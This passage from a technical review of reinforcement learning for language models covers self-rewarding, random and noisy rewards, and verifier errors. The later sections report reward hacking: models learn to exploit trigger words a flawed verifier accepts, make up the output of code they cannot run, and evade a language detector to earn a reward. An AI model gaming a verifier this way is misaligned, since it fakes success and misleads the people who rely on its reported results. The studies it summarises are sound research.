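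The second way uses the log-probability as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for leaving the original model. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results. The ratio between outputs with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 rises only from 1.14 to 1.31. Making the first 99 times as likely as the second takes a β of about 0.03. The theorem for this route therefore requires a margin, a minimum ratio between the probabilities of the most likely output and the runner-up. The filter needs no margin because it keeps the more likely output whenever both appear in a batch, however close their probabilities are. However, reinforcement learning can explore deliberately, and Huang and colleagues show that this can remove the dependence on C if what the model learns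 about some outputs carries over to others.

These theorems all guarantee convergence to the model's most likely output. They don't establish that this output is good, and Huang and colleagues call its usefulness a "tacit assumption" of their framework.

### When the most common answer sets the reward

An agent can also judge its own outputs by whether they agree with each other. It answers a question several times, and each output earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effects of training on this reward.

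In round k the agent seeks a policy with a high expected reward that stays close to its current policy π_k:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The solution is well known and multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. Outputs with the majority answer therefore gain a factor of e^(1/β) and all others a factor of 1. If m_k is the total probability of the majority answer, then

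$$m_{k+1} = \frac{m_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{m_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m_k}$$

Each round multiplies the odds m/(1 − m) by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and m starting at 0.40, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and then 13.4 over three rounds. The table gives the probabilities for a question where one other answer starts at 0.35.

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
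| Second most common | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the most common answer is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 93%. If the second most common answer is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. In both cases the agent computes the same rewards and makes the same updates, and its average reward rises to the same level. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, warn more generally that when one model supplies the proposals, the target and the judgement, a rising score may reflect the model's growing agreement with itself rather than growing competence.

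The theorem of He and colleagues states that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. If each round reaches its optimum, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round (0.37 here). Outputs that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. Because a real training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum, it also assumes that the majority answer's probability rises in every round. This second assumption is not quite enough, because a probability that went 0.40, 0.45, 0.475 and so on would rise in every round but converge to 0.50. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance, and the result holds under that condition.

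The derivation also updates the reference point as the agent changes. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the majority's share in the example would reach 0.64 and stay there. A fixed reference therefore limits both harm and benefit, as it does with an external verifier.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples. With eight, an answer with probability 0.35 gets more votes than one with probability 0.40 in about 36% of groups if the other answers are all rare. When two answers start this close, chance early in training can decide which one becomes dominant.

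He et al. give only a sketch of a similar argument for rewards based on the model's confidence in its output. A more probable output gets a higher reward, which makes it more probable still. One common confidence measure, which rewards distance from a uniform distribution, needs separate treatment. In their training runs, accuracy typically rose and then fell.

### Three places where judgement can enter

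Judgement can serve as the reward. Suppose a constant outside reward c is added to the agent's own score sᵢ for each output. The group average is then c plus the average score, so

$$r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) = s_i - \operatorname{mean}(s)$$

and the constant drops out. The agent learns from its own scores exactly as it would without the outside reward. A coin toss does not drop out like this. It adds noise, and the agent needs more updates for the same gain. A misleading verifier competes with the agent's judgement. If both give rewards of 0 or 1 and count equally, good programs earn more than bad ones on average by the sum of the two Youden indices. An agent whose own judgement has J = 0.4 could still improve slowly beside a verifier with J = −0.3, but not beside one with J = −0.5.

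An agent can also use its judgement to filter training data, as in the two-draft example. Fine-tuning on the kept drafts does not use the outside reward, so the gain is the same whether that reward is constant, random or inverted, as long as no other training step uses it.

The last route is revision before submission. The agent drafts a program, looks for faults, rewrites it and submits the result. Revision can produce code that appeared in no draft, which choosing between drafts cannot do, but it can also break something that worked. If the example agent repairs 20% of its bad drafts and spoils 10% of its good ones, the share of good programs rises from 40% of drafts to 48% of submissions. Under a constant reward, though, every submission has an advantage of zero, so the parameters don't change and revision gives the same improvement from 40% to 48% in every episode. To carry the gain forward,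 the training procedure would have to fine-tune on the revised programs, or the agent would have to keep notes that it reads in later episodes.

So an agent could judge its programs perfectly and still learn nothing under a constant reward, if its judgement doesn't affect the update. In the first two routes, whoever designs the training has to connect the judgement to the update.

### Whether the model prior is a ceiling

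He and colleagues conclude that what a model already knows limits the rewards it can generate from its own confidence or agreement. Self-judgement can still take an agent's accuracy on single attempts beyond that of its model prior. The majority vote in the table, for example, can raise it from 40% to 93%.

For majority voting, the theorem implies a more exact limit. Final accuracy equals the share of tasks on which the right answer was initially the most common. Suppose the right answer is the most common on 60% of tasks, with probability 0.40, and on the rest it has probability 0.35 while a wrong answer has 0.40. The agent's accuracy then rises from 38% to 60%. If the right answer were the most common on only 30% of tasks, accuracy would fall from 36.5% to 30%.

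That limit applies to evaluators that favour whatever the agent already produces most often, but explicit grading can rank outputs differently. Suppose that, on the question where the right answer has probability 0.35 and a wrong one 0.40, the agent grades each output by working through it, and passes the right answer 70% of the time and every wrong answer 50% of the time. One round of training on these grades with β = 1 moves the right answer to 0.40 and the wrong one to 0.37, and later rounds widen the gap. The grades come from the same model, so in that sense nothing has come from outside the prior, yet the agent now prefers an answer that its prior ranked second. If the agent shared the misconception behind the wrong answer and passed that answer 80% of the time, the same training would reinforce the error.

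The convergence results of Huang and colleagues do not cover such a grader, because they apply only when the score is the original model's log-probability. Their general definition of sharpening does allow one, but the original model supplies all the grades, so the agent can at best produce whatever that fixed grader ranks highest. In practice, the agent may grade with the parameters it is training, so its judgement may improve or deteriorate along with its writing. The theorems do not establish whether the agent would improve in that case.

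The assumption of a stable majority also considers each task separately. Because tasks share parameters, training on one can change which answer is most common on another. He et al. trained a model on individual problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. This is less surprising given that, when they trained the model on those two problems directly, its most confident samples were usually correct already.

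Computation from outside the model is a larger exception. An agent that writes its own tests and runs its program against them learns what the program does, which it may not have been able to predict from reading the code. For this reason, He and colleagues count program execution and proof checkers as external rewards, and expect them to keep working as the agent improves. They also count self-verification as external when checking is much easier than solving, even though the model does the checking. Calling this external is debatable, but Zenil and colleagues draw a similar line. They require a process that tests proposals against something other than the model's current output distribution, and they accept a neural network as the tester if it really carries out the test.

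An agent cannot get some missing information by checking its work, however thoroughly. If a request doesn't specify whether a program should skip invalid entries or stop at them, and the agent has no evidence about what the user wants, it can verify both versions and still have no basis for choosing between them.

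## Experiments with random, constant and wrong rewards

In June 2025 Shao and colleagues reported the result mentioned in the first section, that a coin-toss reward raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20 points. Theory allows such a gain but gives no reason to expect one. Several research groups have since tried to find out what caused the gain and whether the model got any better at mathematics.

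### The original experiment

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, with different rewards. They tested the copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which the untrained model solved 49.4%. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
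| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

With random rewards given at probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, the model reached similar scores at different speeds, and only a constant reward left it unchanged.

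Two features of the experiment make the gain from rewarding wrong answers less surprising. To build this reward, Shao and colleagues had the original model answer each training problem many times and kept the problems on which its most common answer was wrong. They then rewarded outputs that gave that wrong answer. An output can earn this reward only by reaching a final answer and presenting it legibly, so the reward also encourages the habits that the format reward encourages. The test problems were also different from the training problems, so learning a wrong answer in training need not cause errors on the test.

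A fully inverted reward is more harmful because it rewards every kind of failure, including garbled and unfinished outputs. Wu and colleagues at Fudan University tested one on arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, and performance collapsed quickly.

Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the result itself. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more after training with any of the spurious rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. Accuracy also rose when the researchers prompted the model to use code or rewarded it for doing so. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much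 of what training does for these models is make them use code more.

By these figures, the increased use of code explains at most about half of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the use of code from 65% to 90% would have increased the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have increased the score to 60.9%. Training with the random reward increased the score to 70.8%, so it must also have made at least one kind of answer more accurate.

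General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. But Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models generally stayed about the same or got worse under spurious rewards, and OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

### How low the starting score was

A gain can look large because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this objection against several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting, which requires no training.

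Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. The same group's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. If the gains from prompting and training are both measured from the same 49.4% baseline, training with the random reward raised the score by only 2 points more than that prompt did, and training with the correct reward by about 10 points more.

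Wu and colleagues found that part of the reason is the official evaluation format, which wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The base model had not learned from text with such markers, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they were present. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model already had without the template. A version of the model that had already learned the template gained very little.

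According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) also attribute the gains to evaluation artefacts, along with heuristics in the training algorithms. In the experiments by Oertell and colleagues, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Users who send questions in the default format do get better answers after training. But the model has not become better at mathematics if it has only learned to do in that format what it could already do in another.

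### Memorized problems

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is *contamination*, meaning that a model's pretraining data included the test problems and their solutions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

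Results on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 percentage points, where one problem is worth 3.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data of all their models, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

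For a direct test, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have memorized, so they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others, with either five or ten steps of calculation each. The answers often have many decimal places, and exact matches are rare, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit for coming close. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it was

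$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward Qwen improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards it made small, erratic gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems.

The result shows that random rewards do not help Qwen with every kind of mathematics. It is weaker evidence that Qwen memorized MATH-500 problems, because the two tests differ in more than how familiar they are to the model. A long decimal calculation offers few chances to choose a better method. Wu and colleagues also report that the model typically gave tokens in the ten-step problems a probability of about 0.5, whereas correct answers on MATH-500 tended to have high probabilities. A model that could solve MATH-500 problems without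 having memorized them would show the same contrast.

A similar doubt applies to Wu and colleagues' comparison of outputs before and after training. After training with random rewards, the textual overlap between old and new outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They interpret the high overlap on MATH-500 as retrieval from memory, but it would also be high if training had mainly changed how the model presented solutions it was already giving.

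Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They first measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. Over 150 steps of training on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They conclude that Qwen was forming a shortcut from particular questions to stored answers, at the expense of its general language ability.

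Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy came back. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research associates with stored facts, recovered more accuracy than copying the attention heads. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. Copying earlier layers also worked well, so the evidence for this location is the drop after layer 20 and a second measure that starts to rise at the same depth. Llama showed no comparable pattern. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect on Qwen's scores by scaling the activity of certain neurons in these layers.

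The intervention is good evidence that these neurons matter to the gain, but it is less clear that they do so through recall. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had only learned to present its answers properly. They chose MinervaMath as a second contaminated test because its scores rose sharply under spurious rewards, but in the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen had reproduced the missing text for only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems (0.37%).

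Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as an uncontaminated comparison. Accuracy on it rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. The researchers suggest these gains come from better formatting and abilities the model already had. Both could also contribute to the gains on MATH-500.

### The model's starting accuracy

Chen and colleagues dispute that gains from random rewards require contamination. They report such gains, mainly on MATH-500, in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The Llama result matters more than the QwQ result because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and may share some of its training data. Shao and colleagues got a different result for Llama. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs and may therefore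 start out better at mathematics.

They explain this with the reward-misalignment model from the theory section, in which coin-toss rewards go to fewer wrong outputs when the model being trained is accurate. It accounts for smaller fluctuations in strong models but not for a rise in accuracy.

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of output quality from that of the model being trained. They used two *checkpoints*, or saved intermediate versions, of OLMo 2. The earlier one comes from the end of pre-training on a broad collection of text, mostly from the web. The later one has had 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, which uses more selective and task-focused material. Each checkpoint generated a set of outputs, and a coin toss assigned the rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs of 500 updates per combination, and tested the trained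 models on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Source of the outputs | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Final accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Learners with the same source received identical outputs and rewards, so the coin rewarded the same wrong outputs for both. The mechanism Chen and colleagues propose therefore cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. The source also mattered, since both learners gained three to five times as much from the later checkpoint's outputs as from the earlier one's.

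These means depend heavily on a few runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's outputs, its sixteen runs gained about 72 points in total, 66.5 of them from the run that reached 80.0%. The other fifteen gained less than half a point each on average. The comparison on the later checkpoint's outputs is more robust, because the later checkpoint's mean gain there would still be 11.7 points without its best run.

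The experiment also does not fully rule out starting accuracy as an explanation, since the learner that gained more also started out more accurate. Mao and colleagues do, however, have evidence that accuracy before training can be a poor predictor of accuracy after it. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

### What the prompts contribute

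A random reward can reinforce only the outputs that the training prompts elicit, so Clay and colleagues varied the prompts while giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards between 0 and 1. Training on 100 mathematics problems reproduced the gains of the original experiment. Training on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, barely changed the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark and lowered it on AMC, another set of competition problems. Entropy stayed low during training on the mathematics problems, but with the WildChat prompts it jumped at the first step and remained high.

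According to Clay and colleagues, random rewards on a few similar prompts keep reinforcing the answers the model already tends to give, while on a broad mixture they reward every kind of behaviour alike and gradually erase what the model has learned. The comparison changes both the subject and the number of prompts, and they emphasize the repetition of a small set. But Shao and colleagues obtained their gains with a far larger set of mathematics problems, so gains cannot depend on that much repetition.

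Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Within 400 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores fell much less on a general knowledge test (from about 65% to 62%) and a test of following instructions (from about 79% to 77%). With 10,000 prompts from mathematics, code and instruction following, the model's scores collapsed on all three tests.

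They explain the narrow result as the model concentrating on what it already favoured, which helps or harms depending on its initial accuracy. This does not fit a model that started at 86% accuracy, which should have improved if each problem's probability had moved to the most common answer. A more likely cause is a change in some habit that affects many mathematics problems at once, such as how the model lays out a solution. That would be consistent with chance drift in shared parameters and would also explain why the damage stayed mostly within mathematics. Only several runs could establish whether a fall of this size is typical, but even a single case counts against the idea that high accuracy protects a model from random rewards.

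In the random-token experiment mentioned in the theory section, Mao and colleagues removed the problems but kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a separate line. The OLMo 2 checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems, and the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy in all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

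The training prompts contained no problems, so the model cannot have practised recalling answers to test problems in any run. The rewards can only have reinforced a general way of responding to the instruction, which may have little to do with arithmetic. For example, Mao and colleagues cut off every answer after 96 tokens, so a model that began to write shorter working could improve just by finishing more often.

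### Stages of training and the luck of the seed

To see when a model starts to respond to random rewards, Mao and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 from its pre-training and mid-training. They describe three stages. Early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, the model is "dormant". Correct rewards raised its accuracy on the word problems by an average of 0.4 points, and random rewards by 0.5. By the end of pre-training it is "receptive", and correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards by only 4.3. Soon after mid-training begins, it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

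Mid-training had introduced material in the style of these word problems, including the GSM8K training set. The new stage therefore coincides with the model's exposure to the kind of solution the test requires. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints on worked solutions with the numbers masked. This too had its strongest effect on the later checkpoints, which suggests that the form of the solutions matters. The timing of the stages varies across models and tasks. OLMo 3 began to respond to random rewards later in mid-training, and SmolLM2, a smaller model, never did at the checkpoints they tested. On programming tasks, OLMo 2 started to gain from random rewards at the same time as from correct ones.

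The results are less dependable than the word "autodidactic" suggests. The mean gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 4. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three, after 5, 21 and 42 billion tokens. If mid-training had given the model a lasting ability to teach itself, that ability should not appear and disappear between checkpoints.

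Variation this large also makes it harder to compare model families. A researcher who ran the experiment once and judged it by the best checkpoint would have had an even chance of concluding that random rewards do nothing for OLMo 2.

When runs differ this much, picking the best one requires the answer key, which reintroduces information about correctness, as the theory section explained. Suppose that random rewards change accuracy by zero points on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. The best of eight runs will then show an average gain of about 14 points, and the best of 32 about 21. Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. Testing the chosen model on fresh problems gives an unbiased score for that model, but the answer key was still used to select it.

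Mao and colleagues use the mean over runs in their formal measure, but several of their most striking figures are maxima, including the 68.5% in the random-token experiment. Maxima can still be compared if both sides had the same number of runs. With 32 runs each, 68.5% against 23% shows that the instruction made large improvements possible, but not that the average run improved.

### New ability or readier use of old ability

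Qwen's low starting score probably explains much of its gain on MATH-500, and memorized problems may explain some of the rest. Memorized test problems cannot explain gains on newly generated word problems, especially when the training prompts contained no problems. The OLMo 3 run shows that high starting accuracy does not reliably lead to a gain. The prompts and the model's state both affect how much random rewards can change the model, but they do not determine whether the change is useful.

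It remains unclear why random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than lowering it. Accuracy rose at all four reward probabilities that Shao and colleagues tried, and again when Wu and colleagues and Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six results would be rises about one time in 64. A plausible explanation is that the model started with a format that suited it badly, so most changes in its habits were improvements. None of these experiments isolates that cause, and researchers who disagree about the role of clipping have not settled on an alternative.

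These experiments show little sign that the models gained new abilities. The closest to a direct test is Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which correct rewards took Qwen past the best of its original 16 attempts and random rewards did not. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards created no new capabilities with either narrow or broad prompts. Shao and colleagues write in the February 2026 revision of their paper that gains from such rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

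Mao and colleagues are more hopeful and think training may help a model combine knowledge and skills it already has, though they accept that the model may only learn to produce correct responses more reliably. They leave the most informative measurement, pass@k before and after training with random rewards, to future work. Without it, even a rise from 13.5% to 77.5% is not evidence of a new ability, because a model that solves each problem in one attempt out of ten already has a pass@16 of 81%.

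The experiments also give no evidence that the model was applying a standard of its own. An agent that used such a standard to guide its training should improve in most runs, but half the runs at the most responsive OLMo 2 checkpoint produced little or no gain on average.

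## Experiments with rewards that are right only some of the time

Unlike a coin toss, most real verifiers provide some information about quality, but they also make errors, such as rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format or accepting programs with bugs that their tests miss. According to the equation of motion in the theory section, any verifier with J above zero eventually leads an agent to good outputs, so the agent should need very little information to improve. Researchers have tested this by adding errors to accurate verifiers, and found that the kind of error can matter more than J.

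### Training on both sides of J = 0

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, to write Python programs. Their verifier ran unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random, with separate probabilities for correct and incorrect programs. Each run used GRPO with groups of eight and went through 10,239 training tasks twice, in 1,410 updates. They ran every setting five times and tested the models on 594 other tasks. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these at the first attempt.

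| J | Good programs rejected | Bad programs accepted | Advantage gap at the start | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 2.26 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 1.38 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.75 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0.60 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | −0.19 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The advantage gaps follow from GRPO's update rule if the model solves every task 12.8% of the time, which is a simplification.

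Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, and larger gaps went with larger gains. Even the verifier that rejected 70% of good programs was useful. The two verifiers with J = 0.3 are the strict and lenient ones from the theory section, and the strict one did better. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formulas for how fast errors disappear late in training, but those formulas predict an advantage for the lenient verifier. The gaps at the start of training, when most programs are bad, correctly predict an advantage for the strict one.

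When the gap was below zero, the model lost almost all of its ability. The equation predicts the direction of this change but not its size. If losses scaled with the gap as gains did, the model would have lost less than one point at a gap of −0.19. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models wrote longer outputs, which ran over the length limit and received zero, adding false negatives. This is probably not the full explanation, because an unfinished program does not work, so zero is the correct reward. Programming may also be easier to unlearn than to learn, because a single bad habit, such as a recurring syntax error, ruins programs on every task. Only one setting had a gap below zero, so it is hard to say more.

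The results therefore only partly supported the claim of "rate, not fate". Noise slowed learning without reversing it, but none of the noisy runs caught up with training on the accurate verifier in 1,410 updates, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would end. When the training budget is fixed, slower learning produces a worse model.

### Errors the agent can trigger

The flips in these runs depended only on whether a program worked. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts every good program, and also any program with the comment "all tests pass". The example agent, whose programs are good 40% of the time, writes this comment in 5% of its good programs and 5% of its bad ones. The verifier then accepts only 5% of bad programs, so J is 0.95.

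By contrast, the noisy verifier from the first section accepts 80% of good programs and a random 30% of bad ones, for a J of 0.5. With that verifier, a bad program that earns a reward once is no more likely to earn it again, so over many attempts the only reliable way to earn more is to write more good programs. With the other verifier, a program with the comment always earns 1, while a program without it earns 0.4 on average, so training makes the comment more common. Once every program has the comment, the verifier accepts everything, J is zero and learning stops.

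Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested errors of this kind on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave the verifier one flaw at a time. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

| The verifier's flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
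| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

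Random errors did limited damage, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting answers in a particular format had little effect because the models learned to avoid that format. Egashira and colleagues also tested a more extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all right answers, so J was close to zero. Both models improved after Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

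Consistent false positives were worse. A verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every output by about step 50, which left the models little to learn from. Their final accuracy also overstates the effect of training, because untrained Qwen already scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled from it at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models did not just insert them into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, which is the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier:

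$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage under the perfect verifier. C is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than average.

They then used three-word phrases as triggers. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's outputs, and "reason step by" in 12.8%. Since over 80% of outputs were wrong, at most about 15% of the wrong ones could contain either phrase, so J was at least about 0.85 for both verifiers. "To the result" had a conditional advantage of 0.27, and the model trained on it finished with 68% of its answers correct. The model trained on "reason step by", which had a conditional advantage of −0.13, ended up repeating its instructions, with 2% correct. OLMo had reached 87.4% with random false positives and a J of only 0.5, so J at the start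 of training predicted the outcome poorly.

How often the model uses the trigger before training also matters. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and the model trained on it still reached 89%. It probably learned to answer correctly before it began using the phrase more often. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that flaw did not harm it.

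A trigger also has to be rewarded reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" earned a reward 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word because they already earned more by answering correctly.

### When the errors differ from task to task

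Real test suites make consistent errors too, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one task rarely helps with another. These errors made little difference to training in Zhang's experiment from the first section, where models trained on the original, leaky tests finished only 0.20 points behind those trained on the extended tests. Zhang had *preregistered* the design, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, and had decided that a deficit of 1.5 points on held-out tasks would count as harm. The upper confidence bound on the measured deficit was 0.75 points.

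The errors did not compound during training either. Of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests, 14.5% failed the extended tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share also did not grow when Zhang repeated the experiment with small models from DeepSeek and Meta's Llama family, or in runs twice as long, although the Llama runs had too little statistical power to rule out a rise of about four percentage points.

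Many real bugs still received the leaked reward. In the audit mentioned in the first section, Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the first model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coder, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The share was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for Llama. The audit was exploratory. Its first set of rules gave 68.8% for Qwen, but each revision could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong.

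The untrained models already made most of these mistakes. Zhang examined 11 tasks on which wrong programs kept earning rewards. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among the trained models'. Training had no common trick to reinforce, because a bug that earns reward on one task does not earn it on the next. This probably explains much of the contrast with "python", which earned reward on every problem. The theory section's warning about a common program with an uncaught bug would still apply if the agent practised the same few tasks for long enough.

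It is less clear whether training on leaky tests hurts performance specifically on tasks with weak tests. On held-out tasks whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained on the extended tests scored 1.6 points higher than those trained on the original tests, but in the DeepSeek family they scored 1.4 points lower. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find exploits that they missed.

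### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The idea that a learner can outperform its teacher predates these experiments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors, though simple training on the weak labels left them far short of their full ability. This was supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but the strong models did better for a similar reason. A strong model often already has the relevant knowledge, and correct labels fit that knowledge better than scattered mistakes do.

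This advantage disappears if the model is as likely to produce the wrong answers as the right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Pass@k fell below that of the untrained model for every k above 1. The model was already likely to give these wrong answers, so it could easily earn the reward without exploring others.

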